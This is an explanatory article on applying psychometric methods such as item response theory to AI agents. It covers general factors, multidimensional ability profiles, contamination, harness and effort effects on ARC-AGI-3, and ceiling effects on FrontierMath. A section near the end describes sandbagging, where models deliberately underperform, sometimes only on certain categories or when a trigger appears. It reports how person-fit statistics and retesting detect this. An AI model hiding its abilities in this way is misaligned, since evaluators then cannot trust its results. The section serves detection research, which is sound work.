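Ten tests that all correlate with one another at 0.4 give a share of 46%. If scores are normally distributed, someone who is above average on one of these tests has a 63% chance of being above average on another. A single scale therefore works fairly well for people but misses many of the differences between their abilities. Most psychologists add broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and memory below the general factor, and narrower skills below those. The best-known such hierarchy is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory.

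The statistical pattern is very stable. According to Krakauer, general factors (g) from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. The cause of the pattern remains disputed. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, while Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests correlate because each draws on an overlapping sample of many small mental processes. Other researchers think abilities strengthen one another during childhood. Test makers can leave the cause unresolved as long as the next group of people shows the same correlations as the last.

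### A stronger factor in AI models

AI models show the same pattern, usually in a stronger form. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 12 tests taken by 591 models and found a general factor that explains 66% of the variation. A single factor did not fit well, so they added a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. These shares are not strictly comparable, partly because using few tests inflates them. With five tests, the first component would capture at least 20% even if the tests were unrelated.

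The earlier paper *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) instead found three factors across 29 models, labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The number of factors can therefore depend on which models and tests an analyst includes.

A strong common factor can arise without a trait that the models share. Among children aged 3 to 15, vocabulary and shoe size correlate strongly because both increase with age. Release date is a similar confounder for AI models. In Krakauer's data, date explains 47% of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond. If the two benchmarks had nothing else in common, date would still produce a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58.

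Krakauer removed the trend by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explains only part of the pattern. Models that scored higher than expected on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others.

Model size could explain much of the rest. When a company releases a small and a large model together, the large one usually does better on everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the comprehension factor found by Burnell and colleagues correlates at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Size explains 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Overlapping training data and companies' efforts to improve on the same well-known benchmarks would also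 make scores rise together.

The confounders matter because evaluators often want to compare agents of similar size and date. Krakauer used four benchmarks to look at shorter periods. The first component's share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four later models. This decline might mean newer models are more specialised, but Krakauer acknowledges the samples are too small to confirm it.

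Krakauer also sees signs of specialisation in what remains after removing the first component from the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing a component to which all five benchmarks contribute about equally forces the remainders to add up to roughly zero, so pure noise would give an average correlation of about −0.25. The positive correlation (0.59) between the remainders for MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is better evidence that some benchmarks share a narrower ability.

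All these analyses look at language models, mostly answering written questions. General agents also have to use screens, remember what they have done and recover from mistakes. METR found much shorter time horizons on visual computer tasks, which suggests that a difficulty scale built from one kind of work may fail badly on another.

### How uneven abilities break the order

In this invented example, three agents attempt easy and hard tasks in two fields.

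| | Easy coding | Hard coding | Easy visual | Hard visual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 80% | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| Agent B | 20% | 5% | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Agent C | 85% | 15% | 85% | 15% | 50% |

Hard coding tasks are much easier than easy visual tasks for agent A and much harder for agent B, so no single order of difficulty fits both. The Rasch model gives all three agents the same ability because they solve the same share of tasks. It predicts that each will solve about 33% of the hard coding tasks, but they actually solve 80%, 5% and 15%.

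Multidimensional IRT deals with this by giving each agent several abilities. For a task that needs coding (θ₁) and vision (θ₂), one common formula is:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

Here a₁ and a₂ show how much the task depends on each ability, and d is its overall difficulty. The task no longer has one level of ability at which agents succeed half the time, because many combinations of θ₁ and θ₂ give P = 0.5. If a₁ = a₂ = 1 and d = 2, an agent with abilities of 3 and −1 succeeds half the time, and so does one with abilities of 1 and 1.

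This model is called compensatory because strong coding can make up for weak vision. That is often unrealistic. An agent that cannot find a button on the screen will not be saved by its programming skill. A non-compensatory model multiplies the chances of meeting each requirement:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

With b₁ = b₂ = 0, the uneven agent now succeeds 26% of the time and the balanced one 53%. Choosing between the models requires results from agents with uneven abilities, because results from balanced agents do not show whether strength in one ability can offset weakness in another.

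Extra dimensions also make the results harder to interpret. In the compensatory model, an evaluator can rotate the axes, replacing "coding" and "vision" with two mixtures of them, without changing any prediction. The evaluator then has to decide on other grounds what each dimension measures.

### Capability and generality

In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed describing an agent with two numbers instead of a long list of abilities. Capability measures how difficult a task the agent can solve, and generality measures how evenly it succeeds on tasks up to that difficulty. Both are calculated from the agent characteristic curve, which plots the agent's success rate against task difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve, and generality is high when the curve falls steeply.

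*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) presents an earlier version, which measures generality by how little an agent's results vary among tasks of the same difficulty. If an agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, the variation is zero and generality is infinite. An agent that does this up to difficulty 5 is as general as one that does it up to difficulty 2, but more capable. An agent that fails every task also has infinite generality, so the number is meaningless without a measure of capability.

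In the table above, all three agents have the same capability. Agents A and B each solve 57.5% of the easy tasks and 42.5% of the hard ones, so their curves are almost flat. Agent C solves 85% and 15%, so its curve is steeper and it is more general. The standard deviation of pass-or-fail results within a difficulty level is 0.49 for agents A and B and 0.36 for agent C.

But generality depends on the chosen scale of difficulty. If a test maker graded all visual tasks as harder than all coding tasks, agent A would look more general, with its success falling from 95% to 80%, 20% and 5% as difficulty rose. The shallow curve of Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks could mean that the model's abilities are uneven, or that human working time is a poor guide to difficulty for it. An employer also can't use capability and generality scores alone to predict which tasks an uneven agent will fail, since agents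 A and B have the same scores but would suit opposite jobs.

### Rating each task on many scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives each task a profile of demands and each model a matching profile of abilities. Its set of rated items is called ADeLe, for annotated demand levels. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*.

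ADeLe has 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more:

- Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, spotting relevant information and modelling other people's minds.
- Five cover knowledge, from natural science to everyday facts.
- Two cover other sources of difficulty: how unusual an item is and how long it takes.

A separate value measures how hard the answer is to guess. Each scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three examples. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings.

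The ratings show that benchmarks often measure something other than what their names suggest. A Chinese civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also depends considerably on most of the other abilities. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they cannot separate middling models from strong ones.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate at each level of demand on that scale, leaving out items that demand more on any other scale. The ability is again the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. For example, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Unlike its average score, this value would hardly change if a test maker added many more level 5 items. Because the estimate uses only one model's results, adding new models cannot change it, whereas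 it can change estimates in the Epoch index.

In the profiles of 15 models, larger models score higher on knowledge, and models that reason before answering are better at logic, mathematics and spotting relevant information. The reasoning models also seem better at modelling other minds, although only about 300 items support that finding.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the ratings could predict which items a model would solve. For each model, they trained a simple program on the 18 demands and the guessing value. They compared it with a language model trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a program using numerical representations of the words. In the table, 0.5 again means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. The figures are averages weighted toward stronger models.

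| What was new | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items only | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The ratings predict no better than the trained language model on new items from familiar tasks, but they predict better on unfamiliar material. Their probabilities are also more accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the language model. Predictions were less successful for the strongest models. On new benchmarks, they scored 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, which had solved 84% of all the items. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items, which would be a worse problem for the models of 2026.

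### How far to trust the profiles

The evidence that people understand the scales in the same way comes from five raters, all members of the research team. Three of them rated each of 900 item-scale pairs, then met to settle large disagreements. Their agreement before the meeting averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means as much scatter as random ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86. Raters who had not helped develop the rubrics might have agreed less.

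GPT-4o also rated items for a test that it took. Its successes were the easiest to predict, with a score of 0.88 on familiar tasks, but the score for Llama 3.1 405B was 0.87, so any bias in GPT-4o's favour was probably small.

Evaluators should not read the levels as human success rates, though higher levels can still predict more failures. As a rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues wanted about one person in ten to be able to solve an item at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. But they suggest that the Sally-Anne test may be level 4 for modelling other minds. In this test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test taker has to say where Sally will look, which most five-year-olds do correctly.

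Ability values above 5 are less certain still. To fit each curve, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point with no successes at level 20 and gave it half the total weight. The values for the best models depend partly on this assumption because the items provide little evidence about higher levels.

The scales also overlap. Two pairs correlate above 0.8, and both include the scale for forming concepts and abstractions. Zhou and colleagues reply that an item can still be high on one scale and low on the other, but they accept that such items are uncommon. Until test makers add more of them, a profile cannot reliably show which ability a model lacks. If most items that need abstraction also need logic, for example, a model weak only at logic will look weak at both. Six of the scales predicted success almost as well as the full set, which suggests that many of the others add little for prediction.

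### A battery modelled on human abilities

Another approach takes its list of abilities from research on people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities based on CHC theory, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Both had very uneven profiles, with good results on knowledge and serious weaknesses in storing long-term memories.

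Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system with 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage gets nine points for its speed, even though it cannot retain anything new and so may not deserve to be called generally intelligent. The objection affects lower scores, since two systems with 60% may have quite different weaknesses. It does not affect the definition of AGI itself, because a system with no memory storage can never score more than 90%.

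*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an average that penalises imbalance. It raises each ability score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. A power of 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower powers give more weight to the weakest abilities. A system that scores 90% on nine abilities and 10% on a tenth has an ordinary average of 82%, but its result falls to 72% as p approaches 0 and to 50% at p = −1. A system that scores 82% on every ability gets 82% at every power. The proposed measure combines the results over a range of powers, so it does not depend on choosing one, but a single number still doesn't show which ability is weak.

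The human list may also not suit machines. Psychologists derived CHC theory from correlations among people's scores, and machines' abilities may not divide in the same way. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed because they consider them uninformative about AI systems. The list has a more practical gap for tests of agents, because a system could score 100% without showing that it can pursue a goal over many steps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the list excludes autonomous action and leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

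### The number of items a test needs

Whichever list a test maker chooses, each ability needs its own range of easy and hard items. If all the visual tasks are easy and all the coding tasks are hard, failures on the hard tasks could reflect difficulty in general or weak coding. In the earlier example, 25 Rasch items measured one ability from −3 to 3 with an error of 0.5 to 0.7. Measuring ten separate abilities with the same precision requires 250 items, and measuring 18 requires 450, even if an adaptive test gives each agent only some of them.

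Correlations between abilities can reduce the number of items a test needs. Suppose the evaluator already knows an agent's coding ability, and coding and vision have a correlation of 0.8 among agents. If abilities are normally distributed, this narrows the estimate of the agent's vision ability as much as seven well-placed Rasch items would. With a correlation of 0.4, knowing the coding ability helps less than one such item. Using fewer items is only justified if the correlation also holds among the agents being compared. A correlation of 0.8 across models of all sizes may be much lower among the newest large models.

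The items should also measure abilities separately where possible. A hard coding task is more informative about coding if it requires no vision, and the same goes for testing vision with tasks that require no code. When a task needs both, the test maker can prepare two versions, one with a screenshot and one with a written description of the screen. An agent that succeeds only on the written version probably has trouble with vision. The test also needs some tasks that combine abilities, because an agent that can write code and read a screen separately may still fail when it has to do both at once.

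## Which assumptions about human test takers fail for AI agents?

The formulas of item response theory work on any table of successes and failures, but tests of people also rely on facts about the test takers that may not hold for AI agents. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Most have not seen the questions before, most try, and each keeps the same memory throughout the test.

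### What a high score implies

Psychologists put items such as number series in intelligence tests because people who solve them also tend to learn quickly and do well at other mental work, though few schools or employers need anyone to continue a number series. Psychometricians use the term validity for the evidence that a score indicates these wider abilities, and for intelligence tests that evidence comes from studies of people. The tests can also leave out whatever nearly every adult can do, such as following a conversation.

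An IQ score can indicate much less about a machine's abilities than about a person's. *A Computer Program Capable of Passing I.Q. Tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program with fewer than 1,000 lines of code that had routines for common types of item and could not learn. It scored close to the human average of 100 on most of the published IQ tests they tried. A person with that score can usually hold a job and learn to drive, but the program could only answer the types of item it was written to handle.

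In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged IBM's Watson, a computer system that had just won the quiz show Jeopardy!, to take a specially made set of IQ tests. The challenge had an easier level, where programmers would know the item types in advance, and a harder one, where they would not. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied in *IQ Tests Are Not for Machines, Yet* (2012). They agreed that IQ tests were a better measure than single feats such as winning at chess, but pointed out that a small program had already passed some IQ tests. They preferred items built from a mathematical definition, like those of the C-test.

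Their objection is weaker for today's language models, which show a strong general factor across tests that nobody wrote special routines for. But that factor partly reflects model size and release date, and the evidence for it comes mostly from written questions. Before treating a test score as a sign of wider ability, an evaluator should check whether it predicts success on separate work tasks among agents of similar size and release date.

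### Few, related and short-lived test takers

A test maker who calibrates items on 500 pupils can expect next year's pupils to find roughly the same items hard. The pupils also work separately, so each one adds independent evidence. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) calibrated more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks on 192 language models. This is a large sample of models for AI research, but they warn that future models will need their own calibration.

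The 192 models may give less information than 192 independent test takers, because models from one company often share training data and methods. If each answer gives 0.2 units of information about an item's difficulty, 192 independent models would estimate that difficulty with a standard error of 0.16. But if the models come in 48 families of four, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5 even after allowing for ability, they give only as much information as about 77 independent models, and the standard error rises to 0.26. Doubling the size of every family would reduce it only to 0.24, while doubling the number of families would reduce it to 0.18. An evaluator who can pay for more runs would therefore gain more from testing models from other developers.

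The population of AI agents also changes within months. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, has 21 entries dated between 1 September and 20 November 2026, and 12 of them are from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Fifteen have a score on ARC-AGI-3. Six of these scored above 96%, seven scored about 10% or less, and only two fell in between. Their average is 48%, so an adaptive test that assumed a normal distribution of abilities around the middle would start with tasks much too easy or too hard for nearly every model.

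### Items the test taker has already seen

Exam boards keep questions secret until exam day, and a leak usually reaches only some candidates. But developers train language models on much of the public internet, which may include an entire published benchmark with its answers, a problem evaluators call contamination.

On the earlier test of 25 Rasch items spread from −3 to 3, an agent with θ = 0 should solve 12 or 13 items. If its training data included the answers to the five hardest, it would solve about 17, and its estimated ability would rise from 0 to about 1.3. If many models in the calibration sample had also been trained on those answers, the five items would look easy, and a model that failed them because it had not been trained on the answers would seem weaker than it is.

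A model can also benefit from practice on similar items without having seen the test itself. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent and solve such puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train on the successful reasoning. The developer could repeat this for millions of puzzles, far more than any pupil could practise on.

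The foundation believes that this has happened, deliberately or not. In one test, it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but not that it had seen the private puzzles used for scoring. A model that has practised on a million similar puzzles has a real skill, but its score no longer shows how well it handles unfamiliar problems.

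Keeping test items secret offers only limited protection, because evaluators must send the items to a company's servers to test its commercial model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that this creates some risk of leakage for 120 tasks in ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation published only 25 of 135 games and deliberately made the other 110 different from those. It also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to demonstrate that scores on those games are not evidence of ability.

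Evaluators often look for contamination by comparing scores on old public items with scores on new private ones. This works only if the two sets are equally hard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The semi-private games are also harder for people, so the gap is not evidence of memorisation.

### The same model in different software

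A person uses the same eyes and memory throughout a test, but an agent's memory depends on its harness, which an evaluator can quickly replace. ARC-AGI-3 is the best-documented example of how much the harness matters.

Each ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or select a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The first of several levels is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

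Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level on the first attempt. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game had at least two solvers, though many had six or more. A game solved by two people out of ten has a classical difficulty index of 0.2, and most test makers would call it hard.

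Agents score points for using few actions. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they used and takes the middle person's number as the baseline. (If two people share the middle, it takes the higher number.) An agent's score on the level is:

level score = (human baseline / agent's actions)²

An agent that uses twice as many actions as the baseline on a level scores 25% for that level, and one that uses ten times as many scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, up to a limit. Reasoning doesn't count as an action. Later levels have more weight, so in a game with five levels, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%.

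An ordinary person would not score 100% either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Someone who completes every level with 44% more actions than the baseline gets about that score.

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The low score surprised OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished long video games. OpenAI studied the model's attempts and found two causes of the low score in the harness. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

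OpenAI then ran the model with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but both settings are available to any customer, and neither contains advice about the games.

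In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. With a Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations, the best score was 99.9%. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

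Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, criticises news reports for comparing Astra's 99.9%, scored with the adapter, to Sol's 7.8%, scored in the Standard harness. Astra scored 55 points more than Sol in the Standard harness, and switching Astra to the adapter added another 37. But the article's headline overstates the harness's role, because Sol had the same kind of help in OpenAI's experiment and still scored only 38.3%, on easier games. Both the model and the harness were necessary for a score near 100%.

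Results from later models show that the harness can also change the ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports Standard-harness scores that the foundation released on 4 December. The table compares them with the highest scores in the foundation's results table, which doesn't list the harness used. Faisal attributes the higher scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to an adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
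|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the last column. Gemini 4 Argon is 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 in one column and level with it in the other. Each adapter is also different software, so the last column does not compare the models under equal conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, calls this a potential "parity issue" but accepts general-purpose settings if evaluators report them along with the cost.

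The argument for the Standard harness is that it gives every model the same interface, but that interface can handicap some models more than others, much as a written exam handicaps a pupil who reads poorly. The adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people, because the human testers could also remember their thoughts from earlier moves. A customer who will use a model with its developer's settings should also look at the adapter score.

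When a harness is written specially for a test, part of the score reflects the programmer's work. Researchers at Duke University used three of the public games to develop a harness that lets a model search its own history with code. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on a further game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The foundation keeps such systems off its official leaderboard.

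Some agents compete in a separate contest that runs without internet access and on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on that contest's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with a compressed open model. The agent tests ideas about a game in short bursts of actions and records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices together, so it can't be attributed to the model alone or to any one part of the harness.

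### Effort, budgets and retries

Psychologists try to make people do their best. The ARC Prize Foundation paid its testers $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Some testers rushed, giving up on hard games to try more easy ones, and the foundation excluded their sessions. With agents, the evaluator chooses the effort, often through a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores at four of these settings and the total cost of each run.

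| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort raises the score by 24 points. In the adapter it makes almost no difference, and Constantin notes that Astra scores 96.7% there even with reasoning effort set to none. So no fixed correction for effort would work in both harnesses. Runs with more reasoning also cost less than runs at medium effort, because the model finished the games in fewer actions.

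Limits on a run can also affect scores. The foundation stops an agent on any level where it has used five times as many actions as the median person. This has little effect under the foundation's scoring formula, because a level completed with five times the baseline number of actions earns only 4%. On a test that counts only success or failure, the same limit could turn many slow successes into failures.

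Retries can change a score even more. If an agent has a 30% chance of completing a task and gets five independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. On the Rasch scale, this looks like a gain in ability of about 2.4 units. Retries usually help less than this, because repeated runs of an agent on one task tend to end the same way. The foundation gave its human testers one attempt at each game, although they could restart the current level. An evaluator who compares agents with people should count attempts the same way for both.

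### Answer patterns that do not fit

An agent might also do badly on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. They worry that a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do. Psychometricians have long had methods for finding people who cheat, guess or answer carelessly, such as person-fit statistics, which measure how improbable a test taker's pattern of answers is, given their estimated ability.

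Suppose a test has four Rasch items with difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2. One test taker solves only the two easy items and another solves only the two hard ones. Because each solves two items, both get an ability estimate of θ = 0. At that ability, the chances of solving the four items are 88%, 73%, 27% and 12%. The first test taker's pattern has a probability of 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88, or about 41%. The second's has a probability of 0.12 × 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.12, or about 0.1%, so it is about 400 times less likely.

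To get a number that works for tests of any length, analysts often use this statistic:

person fit = (log probability of the pattern − its expected value) / its standard deviation

The expected value and standard deviation are for a test taker with the same ability who behaves as the model predicts. In the example, the first pattern gets 0.9 and the second gets −4.5. A strongly negative value is a warning that the test taker may not be behaving as the model predicts. The agent that had memorised the five hardest of the 25 items would probably get a strongly negative value too, because a test taker at its inflated ability of about 1.3 would have roughly a 1 in 1,600 chance of solving all five without having memorised them.

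Rivera and colleagues tested this idea by instructing models to sandbag. Some sandbagged only on certain categories of question, and others only when an item contained a trigger. Person-fit statistics detected 90% of the category-based runs and 97% of the trigger-based runs, using a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of honest models.

A false-positive rate of 10% is high if sandbagging is rare. If 5 of 100 models sandbag on certain categories, the method will catch four or five of them but also flag nine or ten models that don't sandbag. A model can also fit badly because its abilities are uneven or because several of its test items have wrong answer keys, so a poor fit is a reason to read the answers but doesn't prove deception.

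Person-fit statistics fail when a model holds back evenly across items (uniform sandbagging). If an agent with ability θ = 2 answers every item as an agent with θ = 0 would, its response pattern is ordinary for θ = 0. Rivera and colleagues therefore compared each model's results with its earlier ones. Retesting a model on 40 items and looking for a change in ability caught 84% of the runs with uniform sandbagging.

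Checking which items a model got right caught 94 to 97% of cases, including those where someone had replaced the model behind a company's interface without notice. This works because models of equal ability fail different items. In 41 pairs of models that a 40-item test could not distinguish, the two models typically differed on about 1,050 of the more than 5,000 questions.

Both remedies need a record of past honest performance, which a new model that has sandbagged from the start doesn't have. The models in the study were also prompted to sandbag, and Rivera and colleagues expect a model trained to hide its ability to be harder to catch.

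### Should AI testing adopt psychometrics or start again?

Rivera and colleagues call IRT a ready-made toolkit and want leading AI companies to adopt it. They argue that human testing has already had to deal with important decisions based on noisy scores that test takers can manipulate. Their strongest results concern how few items a test needs. Three fixed tests of 25 items each, less than 2% of the full set, gave ability estimates within about 5% of a standard deviation of those from all the items. On several single benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items ranked the models in nearly the same order as the whole benchmark.

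IRT also showed why an average over the eight benchmarks can mislead. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward models for refusing harmful requests, and they rank models almost identically, so an average counts the same behaviour twice. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and models that do well on it tend to do worse on the other two. Rivera and colleagues found three separate traits, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Together, these explained 77% of the variation between models.

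Critics can reply that a short test that reproduces the results of a long one has the same faults. If models refuse harmful requests in a benchmark but comply with disguised ones in ordinary use, ten well-chosen questions will mislead an evaluator just as 5,000 would. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, the 2025 paper that calls for measurement invariance, argues that researchers should develop tests for AI systems from scratch, with their own evidence of validity. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argued in 2012 that some principles behind IQ tests might need to be thoroughly revised for machines, because the assumptions about test takers and the distribution of their abilities no longer hold.

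The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rivera and colleagues applied the statistics to questions written for AI systems, and did not give models a human test or compare them with people. The 2025 paper accepts that new tests might build on psychometric methods of construction and validation. It mainly criticizes giving a model a human intelligence or personality test and interpreting the score as one would a person's. The experience with Sanghi and Dowe's program supports that criticism.

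Researchers still dispute whether machines have abilities stable enough for θ to describe. A new theory might define ability and difficulty without a sample of test takers. Kt is one attempt at this, but so far it has worked mainly on sequences. Supporters of IRT could test their position more easily by calibrating a set of agent tasks on systems released before a certain date, then predicting which tasks later systems from other developers will solve in a different harness. If the predictions were hardly better than those from each system's average score, the estimated difficulties would describe little beyond the systems used to calibrate them.

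## How can a test measure agents that solve its hardest tasks?

Even well-calibrated tasks stop measuring the best agents once those agents solve nearly all of them. A test maker can write harder tasks ahead of time, but can learn little from the results about how hard a task is until some agent solves it.

### Difficulty with no upper limit

When no agent in the calibration sample solves an item, the results set only a lower limit on its difficulty. In the Rasch model, an agent with ability θ fails an item of difficulty b with probability 1 / (1 + exp(θ − b)). If ten agents with θ = 2 all fail the same item, the probability of that result keeps rising toward 1 as b increases, so the failures set no upper limit on b.

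| Difficulty b | Chance that all ten agents fail |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 28% |
| 6 | 83% |
| 8 | 98% |
| 10 | 99.7% |

A difficulty b below about 3 is implausible, because ten failures would then be rare. Above that, the chance of ten failures keeps rising with b without reaching a maximum, so a program that looks for the difficulty that best explains the results will move its estimate towards infinity. If all ten agents solve an item, the estimate goes towards minus infinity instead.

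Analysts prevent this with a prior, an assumption about which difficulties are likely before they look at the results. If an analyst assumes that difficulties are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable difficulty for the failed item is 2.9. With a standard deviation of 2 it is 4.2, and with 3 it is 4.9. The ten failures are the same in each case, so only the assumption changes the estimate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) combines several mathematics tests on one scale and penalizes extreme difficulties, which has the same effect as a prior. A test maker who publishes such estimates should mark the items that no agent has solved.

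### How quickly agents reach the ceiling

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, shows how soon a very hard test can become too easy for the best models. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4, the hardest group, originally had 50 problems, 48 of them private. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the best model scored 6.3% and most leading models scored 0%. Later scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The table gives the scores as first published and the number of solved problems each implies.

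| Model | Tier 4 score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 98% | 40 of 41 |

The last row uses a different version of the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another seven in June 2026, so some earlier models may have lost points for right answers. Models had already lost points this way in January 2026, when Epoch AI found a fault in its grading program and raised several models' scores, according to the change log of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. When nearly every model fails a test, faults like these are easily mistaken for difficulty.

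GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41 problems, so its true success rate on problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 99.9%. If the problems were all equally difficult, that range would cover more than five units of ability on the Rasch scale, compared with about 1.3 units for an agent that solved 20 of the 41.

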